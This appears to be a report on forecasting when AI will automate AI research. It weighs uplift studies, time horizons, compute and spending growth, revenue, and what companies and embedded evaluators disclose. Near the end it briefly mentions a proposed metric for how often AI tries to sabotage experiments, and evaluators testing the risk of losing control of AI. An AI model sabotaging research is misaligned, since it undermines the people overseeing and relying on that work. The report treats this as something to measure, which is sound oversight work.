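The return to research is the inverse of the diminishing-returns exponent. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks and rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, that also makes further gains about 15% harder to find, so AI that scores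 one point higher has to add at least 15% to research effort to keep progress from slowing.

To estimate how much AI has sped up research, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, each point increased research speed by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x very likely too high and conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. A note by two of them (METR, 2026) describes the calibration as "very loose".

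The 9% is probably also too high because it covers only labour, while the threshold concerns total research effort. In an estimate the paper cites, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a 4x uplift in labour raises the total by 1.6x, or about 3% per point.

Two other uncertainties have the opposite effect. If algorithmic progress is 10x a year rather than 3x, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The gain per point may also have increased recently, which the average wouldn't show. If uplift was 1.5x after the first ten points and 4x after all sixteen, each of the last six points added about 18%.

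The researchers also suggest estimating the response from spending. The response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by the value of better AI relative to more copies of it. Older studies put this value at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend half their research budgets on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes the share it spends this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding use had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute, so coding use can't have been above 1% of that compute at the start.

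Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish a sustained twofold one. Falling short of that threshold doesn't rule out a temporary or partial acceleration, which can still bring a forecast date forward.

METR's view that AI's help with research caused most of this acceleration is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. Suppose AI accounts for two-thirds of it, and so makes progress 1.6 times as fast on its own. If compute still grows 2.6x a year, software would have to improve about twice as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 24x on Kwa's middle values. Even with the highest returns to labour in his range, it takes almost 7x, well above what Anthropic's staff reported. Either labour matters more to research than Kwa assumes, or much of the acceleration had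 another cause, such as faster growth in compute. Measuring uplift and capability at the same company over the same months would help show which.

### Whether uplift is a better guide than time horizons

Lifland doubted Kwa's claim that even rough estimates of uplift constrain dates much more tightly than time horizons do, because forecasters knew little about the current uplift or its trend. He found it more plausible that uplift would be as informative as time horizons, or slightly more so. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the more informative measure by the end of 2026, though they may have disagreed about how likely that was.

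Kwa supported his claim with a simple backtest. If AI had automated little research before 2025 and a substantial share by 2026, automation must be rising steeply, which makes very late dates unlikely. The calculation is easiest with "excess uplift", the uplift minus 1, because

f / (1 − f) = uplift − 1

In Kwa's model this quantity grows by a constant factor each year as long as effective compute grows steadily. He assumes that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, which is an excess of 0.25, and that uplift was 1.6x a year later, an excess of 0.6. The excess therefore grew 2.4-fold. Automation of 99% means an excess of 99, which is another 165-fold increase and takes

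ln(165) / ln(2.4) = 5.8 years

This gives a date of late 2031. It also implies that 1/v, an influential input, is about 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range. The table shows the results for other starting values.

| Automated in early 2025 | Uplift in early 2026 | Growth of excess uplift | Years from early 2026 to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4x | 1.6x a year | 11.7 |
| 20% | 1.6x | 2.4x a year | 5.8 |
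| 20% | 1.8x | 3.2x a year | 4.1 |
| 20% | 2.0x | 4.0x a year | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.6x | 5.4x a year | 3.0 |
| 5% | 1.6x | 11.4x a year | 2.1 |

Small differences in uplift produce large differences in the forecast date. Kwa took 1.6x from the AI Futures Model's website, and Lifland then told him the correct value was 1.8x, though neither number was a measurement. That correction alone moves the date 1.7 years earlier.

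The starting value matters just as much. Kwa's 20% is an upper limit, so 5.8 years is the longest wait consistent with his figures if uplift was 1.6x. But if the true starting value was 5%, the same uplift implies 99% automation in early 2028. The 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, suggests a very low starting value is possible, at least for experienced programmers.

The backtest also depends on the curve keeping its shape. Kwa accepts that this is the main remaining uncertainty, because the last research tasks AI takes over may be much harder to automate than the first. If the excess grew 2.4x a year until AI could do 80% of tasks, and the growth rate then halved on a log scale, the wait would be 9.5 years instead of 5.8.

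Kwa hoped that data from the second or third quarter of 2026 would prove his point. The survey of technical workers was the most comparable evidence to appear. Respondents recalled an uplift in value of about 1.3x for March 2025 (clawdbytes, 2026) and put it at 1.4x to 2x a year later. Growth from 1.3x to 2x implies 99% automation in 3.8 years, and growth to only 1.4x implies it in 19 years. Most respondents didn't work at AI companies, and the recalled 1.3x is especially doubtful.

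Companies' own data point to faster change but disagree on how fast. Treating OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours as the automation fraction implies that the fraction will reach 99% in about two and a half years. Using Anthropic's 26% figure for the "leads" category instead implies less than a year. Neither is a credible forecast, since neither indicator measures the human time saved, but the gap between the results shows how much the answer depends on the indicator.

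By late 2026, estimates of uplift had become more influential but were still imprecise. The November findings that influenced many forecasters measured faster progress in capability, and uplift was only one possible explanation for it. Selection effects had made METR's trial much less useful. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already judged the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research. It noted that the evidence depended on patchy voluntary releases, which is still largely true.

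Lifland's more modest expectation fits these data better than Kwa's claim. With 20% automation in early 2025 and an uplift of 1.4x to 2x a year later, the backtest gives dates from 2029 to 2037. Varying the growth factor in the AI Futures Model gives a wider range, from 2028 to 2049, but the backtest's range is narrower only because it holds the starting value and the shape of the curve fixed. Uplift may now be the better guide, partly because horizons have become harder to measure too. The data give more support to Kwa's narrower argument against very late dates. Anyone who expects 99% automation in the late 2040s now has to assume that uplift barely grew in 2025 or that the remaining tasks will be much harder.

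### What repeated studies would have to deliver

A single study estimates the current automation fraction, which matters little in Kwa's model. Forecasters need at least two studies to estimate 1/v. Changing 1/v by one standard deviation moves his forecast date by about 1.1 years, so learning 1/v exactly would remove about 1.2 years² of variance. The table shows roughly what share of that variance two studies would remove if excess uplift grows 2.4x a year.

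| Error in each estimate of excess uplift | Studies one year apart | Two years apart | Three years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 84% | 92% |
| 25% | 18% | 46% | 66% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 33% |

If the uplift is 1.6x, measuring its excess over 1x to within 10% means measuring the uplift to within 0.06. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, its estimate for 47 new developers had a standard error of about 6% in completion time. That is an error of 17% in the excess at an uplift of 1.6x, but only about 8% at 4x, where most of the uplift is excess. A trial a few times as large could therefore reach the necessary statistical precision.

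Bias is harder to deal with, but it does little harm if it is the same in every study. If both studies in Kwa's backtest overstated excess uplift by 50%, the growth rate would be correct and the predicted date would be less than six months too early, but if only the second did, the date would be more than two years too early. Researchers should therefore keep the same tasks, type of participant and definition of uplift, even if a better design appears. They could run the new design alongside the old one for one round to see how the results differ.

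The selection problem doesn't meet this condition, because it gets worse as AI improves. Researchers could reduce it by randomly assigning tasks to older or newer AI systems. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept last year's system for some tasks, especially if they are paid well. A single study could also measure growth in uplift across several generations, so researchers would not have to wait two years between studies. A smaller group would still have to work without AI, because comparing two systems gives only the ratio of their uplifts, not how much either speeds up work relative to having no AI.

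The studies would also have to take place where AI research happens, because open-source developers don't compete for experimental compute and make few choices about research direction. An AI company could randomly assign its own staff to older or newer systems for a few weeks and record all the hours they spend, including time instructing agents and checking the agents' work. If it also recorded the compute each project used and the efficiency gained, the company could also estimate how much of the labour uplift reached research output. This second estimate would probably need hundreds of projects, because their results vary so much.

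## Measuring spending and the growth of compute

Spending affects forecasts because it pays for training runs and the experiments that researchers need to improve algorithms. If a developer's budget grows 1.9x a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as many FLOP as the year before, its compute grows about 2.6x a year.

### The slowdown in the models

Kwa's research note for METR assumes growth of 2.6x a year until 2029, after which the rate falls from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. The later part approximates the path in the AI Futures Model. Kwa used the same path in every simulation, so his sensitivity analysis can't show how much the timing of the slowdown matters.

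AI Futures Project estimates that slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff explains about one year of the difference between the forecasts of the model behind *AI 2027* and those of its December 2025 replacement. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year through 2027, because global compute would grow 2.25x a year and the company's share of it 1.5x. By August 2026, AI Futures Project still hadn't updated its compute inputs, although one of the modellers, Brendan Halstead, had come to expect more spending.

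*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that a slowdown has a much larger effect. It assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth soon slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion. If compute growth halves on a log scale, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend.

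Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models. They don't consider the result decisive, and the test doesn't cover their main assumption, which rules out AI labour speeding up research.

The disagreement is about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. When compute growth falls from 2.6x to 2x a year, its direct contribution to effective compute drops from 0.41 to 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute then grows 10% more slowly if software efficiency keeps growing 5x a year, or 27% more slowly if software slows in proportion.

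### Current spending and compute

Company accounts are the most up-to-date source on spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives similar figures of $207 billion for the quarter and almost $750 billion for the year.

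Chip shipments are closer than spending to the inputs used in compute-based forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how researchers estimate them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

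Researchers also use satellite images and permits to track data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Researchers often have to infer an individual developer's compute from other figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's yearly power use into a number of chips by assuming that its new chips match Nvidia's sales mix.

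| Measure | Growth | OOMs a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four large companies | 1.84x in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 0.26 | Includes buildings and equipment for other uses |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x a year since 2024 | 0.40 | Doesn't show who uses the chips |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months, or 2.3x a year | 0.36 | Newer chips do more with the same power |
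| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months, or 3.3x a year | 0.52 | Covers one site at a time |
| Largest training runs | 5x a year since 2020 | 0.70 | Few recent developers publish the data |

Dividing growth in chip shipments by growth in spending suggests that a dollar buys about 1.36 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. The estimate is crude because the two series cover different companies and periods.

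Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This can't continue indefinitely, because it requires AI companies to keep devoting more of their compute to the largest run or obtaining a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at a quarter and grew 1.5x a year, as *AI 2027* assumed for the leading company, it would reach 100% in about mid-2029. Competition from Google, Meta and other users would limit their share well before then.

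The largest gap in the data is the compute used in recent training runs. In July 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. There appears to be no public estimate for the leading closed models released in 2026. The largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it grew 5x in the year after Grok 4, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ if it grew 2.6x. The difference is 0.28 OOMs, or about three months of progress at Kwa's starting rate.

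### Today's level and the date of the slowdown

Suppose a milestone requires 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until a slowdown. The table shows how long it would take to reach the milestone under different slowdowns.

| When growth falls | To 0.8 OOMs a year | To 0.6 | To 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 7.0 years |
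| After 3 years | 4.3 years | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |
| After 4 years or later | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

If growth slows to 0.6 OOMs per year after two years instead of four, the milestone arrives 1.3 years later. An error in the estimate of today's compute matters much less. Overestimating it by 30% makes the milestone look 0.11 OOMs closer than it is, which is about six weeks of growth at the original rate or ten weeks at the slower one.

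If both dates for the slowdown are equally likely, learning the right one removes 0.44 years² of variance from the forecast. If the error in the estimate of today's compute has a standard deviation of 30%, eliminating it removes at most 0.04 years², less than a tenth as much. Uncertainty about how far growth will fall can matter even more than uncertainty about when. If growth falls after two years, the wait is 4.5 years with growth at 0.8 OOMs a year afterward and 7 years at 0.4.

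The timing of a slowdown in compute growth doesn't affect a forecaster who expects the milestone before it happens. Suppose compute is growing by 1 OOM a year, and one person thinks the milestone is 2 OOMs away while another thinks it is 6. If growth falls to 0.6 OOMs a year after two years, the first person expects to wait 2 years and the second 8.7. If it falls after four years instead, the first person's wait is still 2 years, but the second's is 7.3. Evidence that growth will last longer therefore narrows the gap between their forecasts, and evidence of an early slowdown widens it.

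### Signs that growth will slow

Growth in compute may slow partly because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning an AI model and deploying it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns before committing to the next increase, so longer projects also lengthen the wait between investments.

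When the article appeared, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lead times to delay this until about 2035. The length of the delay is uncertain. The article later uses an added lead time of eight months instead of a year, and says four months is plausible.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth at existing rates is feasible until 2030, and that changes in investor sentiment are among the most credible reasons it might not happen. Investors may refuse to fund growth that builders could deliver, so to predict when growth will slow, forecasters need evidence about what investors will fund as well as about engineering limits.

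Spending plans provide some of this evidence. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Spending would grow by 87% in 2026 and 42% in 2027, then almost stop growing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a similar Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for 2027.

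If those forecasts are right and a dollar buys 1.36 times as much compute each year as the year before, the world's AI compute would grow about 2.2x in 2027 and 1.8x in 2028. Growth in compute slows less abruptly than growth in spending because companies keep using the chips they already own. Over the two years, compute would grow 3.9-fold, compared with 6.8-fold at Kwa's rate of 2.6x a year, a difference of 0.24 OOMs. A leading AI company could make up for this difference by taking a larger share of the world's compute.

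However, analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. After the third-quarter results of 2025, they expected the large cloud companies to spend $527 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. The four largest alone now plan to spend at least 37% more than that. If the 2027 forecast of $1.1 trillion were too low by the same proportion, spending would reach $1.5 trillion, almost doubling again. The flat forecast after 2027 may partly reflect analysts' reluctance to extrapolate, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

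Financing is a more worrying sign. Google's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year, Business Standard reports. Meta's and Amazon's were also negative. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. LaC News24 reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Once companies spend more than they earn, further growth in spending depends on what lenders and shareholders will accept. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after their October results.

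Orders, however, suggest that spending will keep growing. The backlog of Google's cloud business, meaning work customers have ordered but not yet received, almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). According to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026), Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion in October. Its shares fell 6% and the cost of insuring its debt reached a new high. A commitment of that size makes spending in the next few years more likely, but makes it harder for Meta to borrow for the years after.

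Announcements of new data centres are too erratic to show a slowdown on their own. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that developers added 25 gigawatts of planned US capacity in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the previous quarter. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets also fell slightly over the year. Yet spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Delays can still be informative when companies explain them. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't show weaker demand.

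Chip shipments are a less ambiguous measure, but they show a slowdown only after a delay. If growth in shipments fell from 2.5x to 2x a year, shipments would be only 20% below trend after a year. It is easy to miss a gap of that size in quarterly figures, which can change by much more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships doubled in a single quarter of 2026, partly because Broadcom switched to a more powerful design.

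### Revenue as a signal

Revenue from AI helps pay for more compute and shows how useful customers find current systems. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for longer ones.

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compiles run rates for the two largest developers. The start-of-year figure for OpenAI below is the combined total minus Anthropic's.

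| Company | Run rate at the start of 2026 | Run rate in July or August 2026 | Growth so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $21 billion | Over $40 billion | About 1.9x |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $65 billion | 7.2x |
| Combined | $30 billion | $105 billion | 3.5x |

The combined run rate needs to reach only $120 billion by the end of the year to pass Kokotajlo's higher threshold. Individually, Anthropic had passed the threshold by July, but OpenAI had grown only about twofold by August. The combined figure is the better test because Anthropic may have taken some of OpenAI's customers.

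None of the run rates is audited. The summer figures come from *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its share. But if OpenAI's method lowered Anthropic's revenue by 20% throughout, combined growth would still be 3.3x, so the accounting makes little difference to the test.

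*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) supports the level of Anthropic's figures. It reports quarterly revenue equivalent to at least $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate the *Financial Times* gave for May. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which Business Standard says it published at the end of October, should contain audited accounts for at least 2025.

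Growth may have slowed since July. According to The Business Times, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue rose about 45% "from a year ago". That would imply revenue of little more than $3 billion, which is inconsistent with the other figures. If the 45% is growth from the second quarter, revenue was about $16.7 billion, or $67 billion a year. Growth of 45% a quarter is still 4.4x a year, but $67 billion is barely above July's run rate of $65 billion, which suggests that revenue rose little in August and September.

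In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a version of its forecasting model that relates the leading AI company's revenue to capability and estimates how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about a year's progress, but the modellers expect growth to slow and assume 5x to 7x a year. This version gave dates similar to those based on time horizons and coding uplift. AI Futures Project finds the agreement encouraging but admits that the modellers may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views.

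A simpler method extrapolates revenue until it is as large as the world economy. Starting from $105 billion in August 2026, revenue reaches $100 trillion in mid-2031 if it grows 4.1x a year, in late 2032 at 3x, and in mid-2036 at 2x. The date depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody expects to stay constant.

The extrapolation is doubtful for several reasons. Fast-growing technology industries have always levelled off before, although AI could be an exception if it can eventually do any kind of work. Revenue can also rise because more people adopt existing AI, or because companies shift compute from research to serving customers, which would slow progress. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may be temporary, since it followed a sudden improvement in coding agents. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it released ChatGPT, then only threefold the following year.

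Revenue is probably more useful for predicting whether investors will keep paying for compute. Estimates cited by You and Bye put revenue from all generative AI at $175 billion to $200 billion a year, about a quarter of the four companies' capital spending. Revenue would catch up in about two years if it tripled each year while spending grew 1.5x, but it would never catch up if both grew 1.5x. This comparison is rough because revenue also has to cover the cost of running AI, and not all of the spending is on AI. But it shows why a fall in revenue growth could slow the growth of compute within a few years, even if AI keeps improving.

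The most useful new data would be how much compute AI companies have contracted for each future year, and what power and financing they have secured for it. Total commitments such as Meta's $825 billion don't show when the compute will arrive. Because very large data centres take two to three years to build, companies would have to contract much of their 2029 capacity by 2027. Contracts can be cancelled or delayed, so some uncertainty would remain. If the data let a forecaster in the earlier example identify the right date for the slowdown 80% of the time, they would remove 0.16 years² of variance, about four times as much as knowing today's compute exactly would.

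## Which results could arrive before the forecast dates

A measurement can improve a forecast only if the result arrives before the milestone does. In AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder milestone was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier and added one by Brendan Halstead, who gives a 60% chance that the milestone arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group has since responded to METR's November findings with new forecasts, so these dates may have moved again.

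Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median date was 2050, assuming the milestone arrives this century. The survey's milestone is more demanding, because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

At the start of December 2026, mid-2028 is 19 months away, mid-2030 is 43 months away, and 2050 is more than 23 years away. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave more time for research.

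### How many results fit in the time left

Kokotajlo thinks coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizon if researchers had measured it well every six months for the past few years. In August the group published a simple model that extrapolates excess coding uplift (the uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is now 2x, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

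If researchers started a series of uplift studies now and finished one every six months, the first three results would arrive in mid-2027, at the end of 2027 and in mid-2028. The third would coincide with Kokotajlo's April median. Seven results would be available by Lifland's median date and about 47 by mid-2050. The table shows how precise the series would be if each study measured excess uplift with an error of 25%, or about a third of a doubling.

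| Results | Date of the latest | Error in growth per year | Error in the change in growth between half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | End of 2027 | 0.91 doublings | No estimate possible |
| 3 | Mid-2028 | 0.46 doublings | 0.79 doublings |
| 5 | Mid-2029 | 0.20 doublings | 0.17 doublings |
| 7 | Mid-2030 | 0.12 doublings | 0.07 doublings |

On Kokotajlo's estimates, the excess doubles 2.4 times a year. Three results would be enough to measure that rate to within about 20%, but not to show whether growth was speeding up. If growth rose from 1.2 doublings in one half-year to 1.4 in the next, the change would be a quarter of the error with three results and almost three times the error with seven. Faster growth would also bring the milestone forward, leaving time for fewer results.

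Results also become less valuable as the milestone approaches. Suppose Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the doubling time has a standard deviation of 1.5 months. On his median path, about 3.5 doublings remain in December 2026, so learning the doubling time exactly would remove 28 months² of variance from his forecast date. By the end of 2027, only about one doubling would remain, and learning it then would remove about 2 months².

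A trial that tests several generations of AI at once would avoid some of this delay, because its first report would already contain a trend.

Slower studies can still be useful to someone who expects an early date. Halstead's forecast gives a 40% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by January 2030, when six half-yearly results would be available, and a 20% chance that it will not have arrived by January 2035, when 16 would be available.

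### What each measurement would take

Researchers rarely publish what their studies cost, so the costs below are rough calculations from simple assumptions.

The larger version of Patel and Han's experiment on algorithmic progress would take about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, pretraining would cost about $90,000. Post-training and staff would probably cost more.

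Measuring time horizons costs more as tasks get longer. METR paid $150 an hour in its first developer trial. At that rate, having three people attempt each task would cost $7,200 for a 16-hour task, $75,000 for one that takes a working month, and $900,000 for one that takes a working year. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, but METR was still publishing new measurements in November 2026.

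A study of the share of cognitive tasks AI can do would need about 1,000 tasks. Each would take seven hours of expert work and five hours of grading, so at $100 an hour the study would cost $1.2 million. Preparation might take a year, and the tasks could become too easy for AI in that time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI now reaches the top scores within months on tests meant to be hard for years.

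METR took about six months to run and report its second uplift trial, which covered about 800 tasks. A trial three times as large would cost about $700,000 in pay if each task took two hours at $150 an hour. An AI company could run its own trial more cheaply. If half of 100 researchers used last year's AI for four weeks and got a fifth less done, the company would lose 40 person-weeks of work.

| Quantity | Shortest time to a usable result | Rough cost | Who holds the data | How the measure fails as AI improves |
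|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3 to 6 months | $90,000 for pretraining, plus post-training and staff | Anyone with public recipes, but only companies for the frontier | Public recipes may fall further behind companies' methods |
| Time horizon | 1 to 2 weeks per system, or 6 months or more with new long tasks | $7,200 to time a 16-hour task, $900,000 for a year-long one | METR | AI completes most of the tasks, and longer ones cost too much to time |
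| Share of cognitive tasks | About a year, then a few months per repeat | $1.2 million | Employers and the workers who do the tasks | Work changes, so the sample becomes outdated |
| Uplift | About 6 months | $700,000, or 40 person-weeks at a company | AI companies | People refuse to work without AI |
| Spending and compute | Up to 3 months, until the next company accounts | A few analysts' time | AI companies, cloud providers and lenders | Growth in compute explains less of AI's progress if AI speeds up research |

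The first round of any of these studies could finish before mid-2028, and cost is a minor obstacle except for very long tasks. For a forecaster who expects an early date, whether AI companies will cooperate therefore matters more than the price of a study.

### Inputs that only the milestone reveals

Researchers can't measure some inputs in advance because they describe the milestone itself. These include the compute requirement, the horizon an Automated Coder needs and the uplift it corresponds to. Until AI replaces a coding staff, forecasters know only that the requirement is above AI's current level. This lower bound becomes useful too late. If AI reached a one-year horizon without replacing a coding staff, Kokotajlo would know that his estimate of the requirement was too low, but he forecasts that horizon for around mid-2028.

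Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing a measure whose final value is less uncertain. For an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's simple uplift model assumes an uplift of 20x, while the full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x. Going from 20x to 32x takes 0.7 doublings of the excess, or three and a half months, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's horizon requirements are 28 months apart if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. This is one reason the AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue.

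When a forecast uses uplift, much of its uncertainty is about the present, and researchers can work to reduce it. Kokotajlo treats METR's estimate of 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on current uplift, and Anthropic's staff estimated 4x. In the simple model, the milestone would arrive 33 months after August 2026 if the true uplift at that date were 1.2x, and 13 months after if it were 4x.

The doubling time is also uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies the excess over 1x doubled every two months. But 1.25x was the median among heavy users of the company's coding agent, while 4x was an average from a later survey about an unusually capable system. AI Futures Project corrects for that system and gets about three and a half months. Using that doubling time instead of five months shortens the wait from August from 21 months to 15.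 A company could learn much more about the trend by asking the same people the same question about each new system.

### What developers already publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research and what the consequences are. It rates how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be for a company. Six of the metrics, such as how often AI tries to sabotage experiments, mainly concern human oversight. The table lists the other eight, which are more useful for timelines.

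| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Public information in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Companies publish many |
| Trials comparing people, AI and teams of both | Moderate | Low to moderate | Mostly trials with outside developers |
| Yearly fall in compute for fixed performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Outside estimates |
| Staff surveys about productivity | High | Low | Some results from Anthropic |
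| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | No regular figures |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Outside estimates |
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | Outside estimates and a few growth figures |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Outside estimates |

Companies mostly publish figures that are easy to collect and not very sensitive, so the missing ones aren't necessarily hard to produce. For example, companies track their compute closely for planning, but in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much they use for pretraining.

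Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful, because they would let readers convert Anthropic's R&D Automation Index into an uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts researchers' screen activity into categories such as writing code, instructing AI and reviewing its output. The main difficulties are protecting employees' privacy and recording work done away from the screen.

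*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently published data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers would also need each model's training compute to estimate algorithmic progress at the frontier from this data.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened. The metrics may also change little at the most important moment. If AI goes from doing 95% of research tasks to 99%, the automation fraction barely moves, but labour uplift rises from 20x to 100x under Kwa's formula. A company that reports only the automated percentage would hide most of this change. Reporting the share of work that still needs people, which falls from 5% to 1%, would be more informative.

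### What evaluators and regulators could reveal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members, desks at the company and access to its internal tools.

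METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can remove passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. The evaluators generally don't see customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture. Anthropic regards information about compute and training as too commercially sensitive to publish.

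The evaluators could therefore confirm that research is speeding up, or that human review is still the bottleneck, but they probably won't publish the compute figures forecasters need. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work, so the arrangement won't automatically improve METR's studies of time horizons and uplift.

The evaluators' main task is to assess safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, proposes that they test developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. But early access would also help forecast timelines. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a release miss risks from earlier internal use. Forecasters can also learn about models late. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before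 the company announced it.

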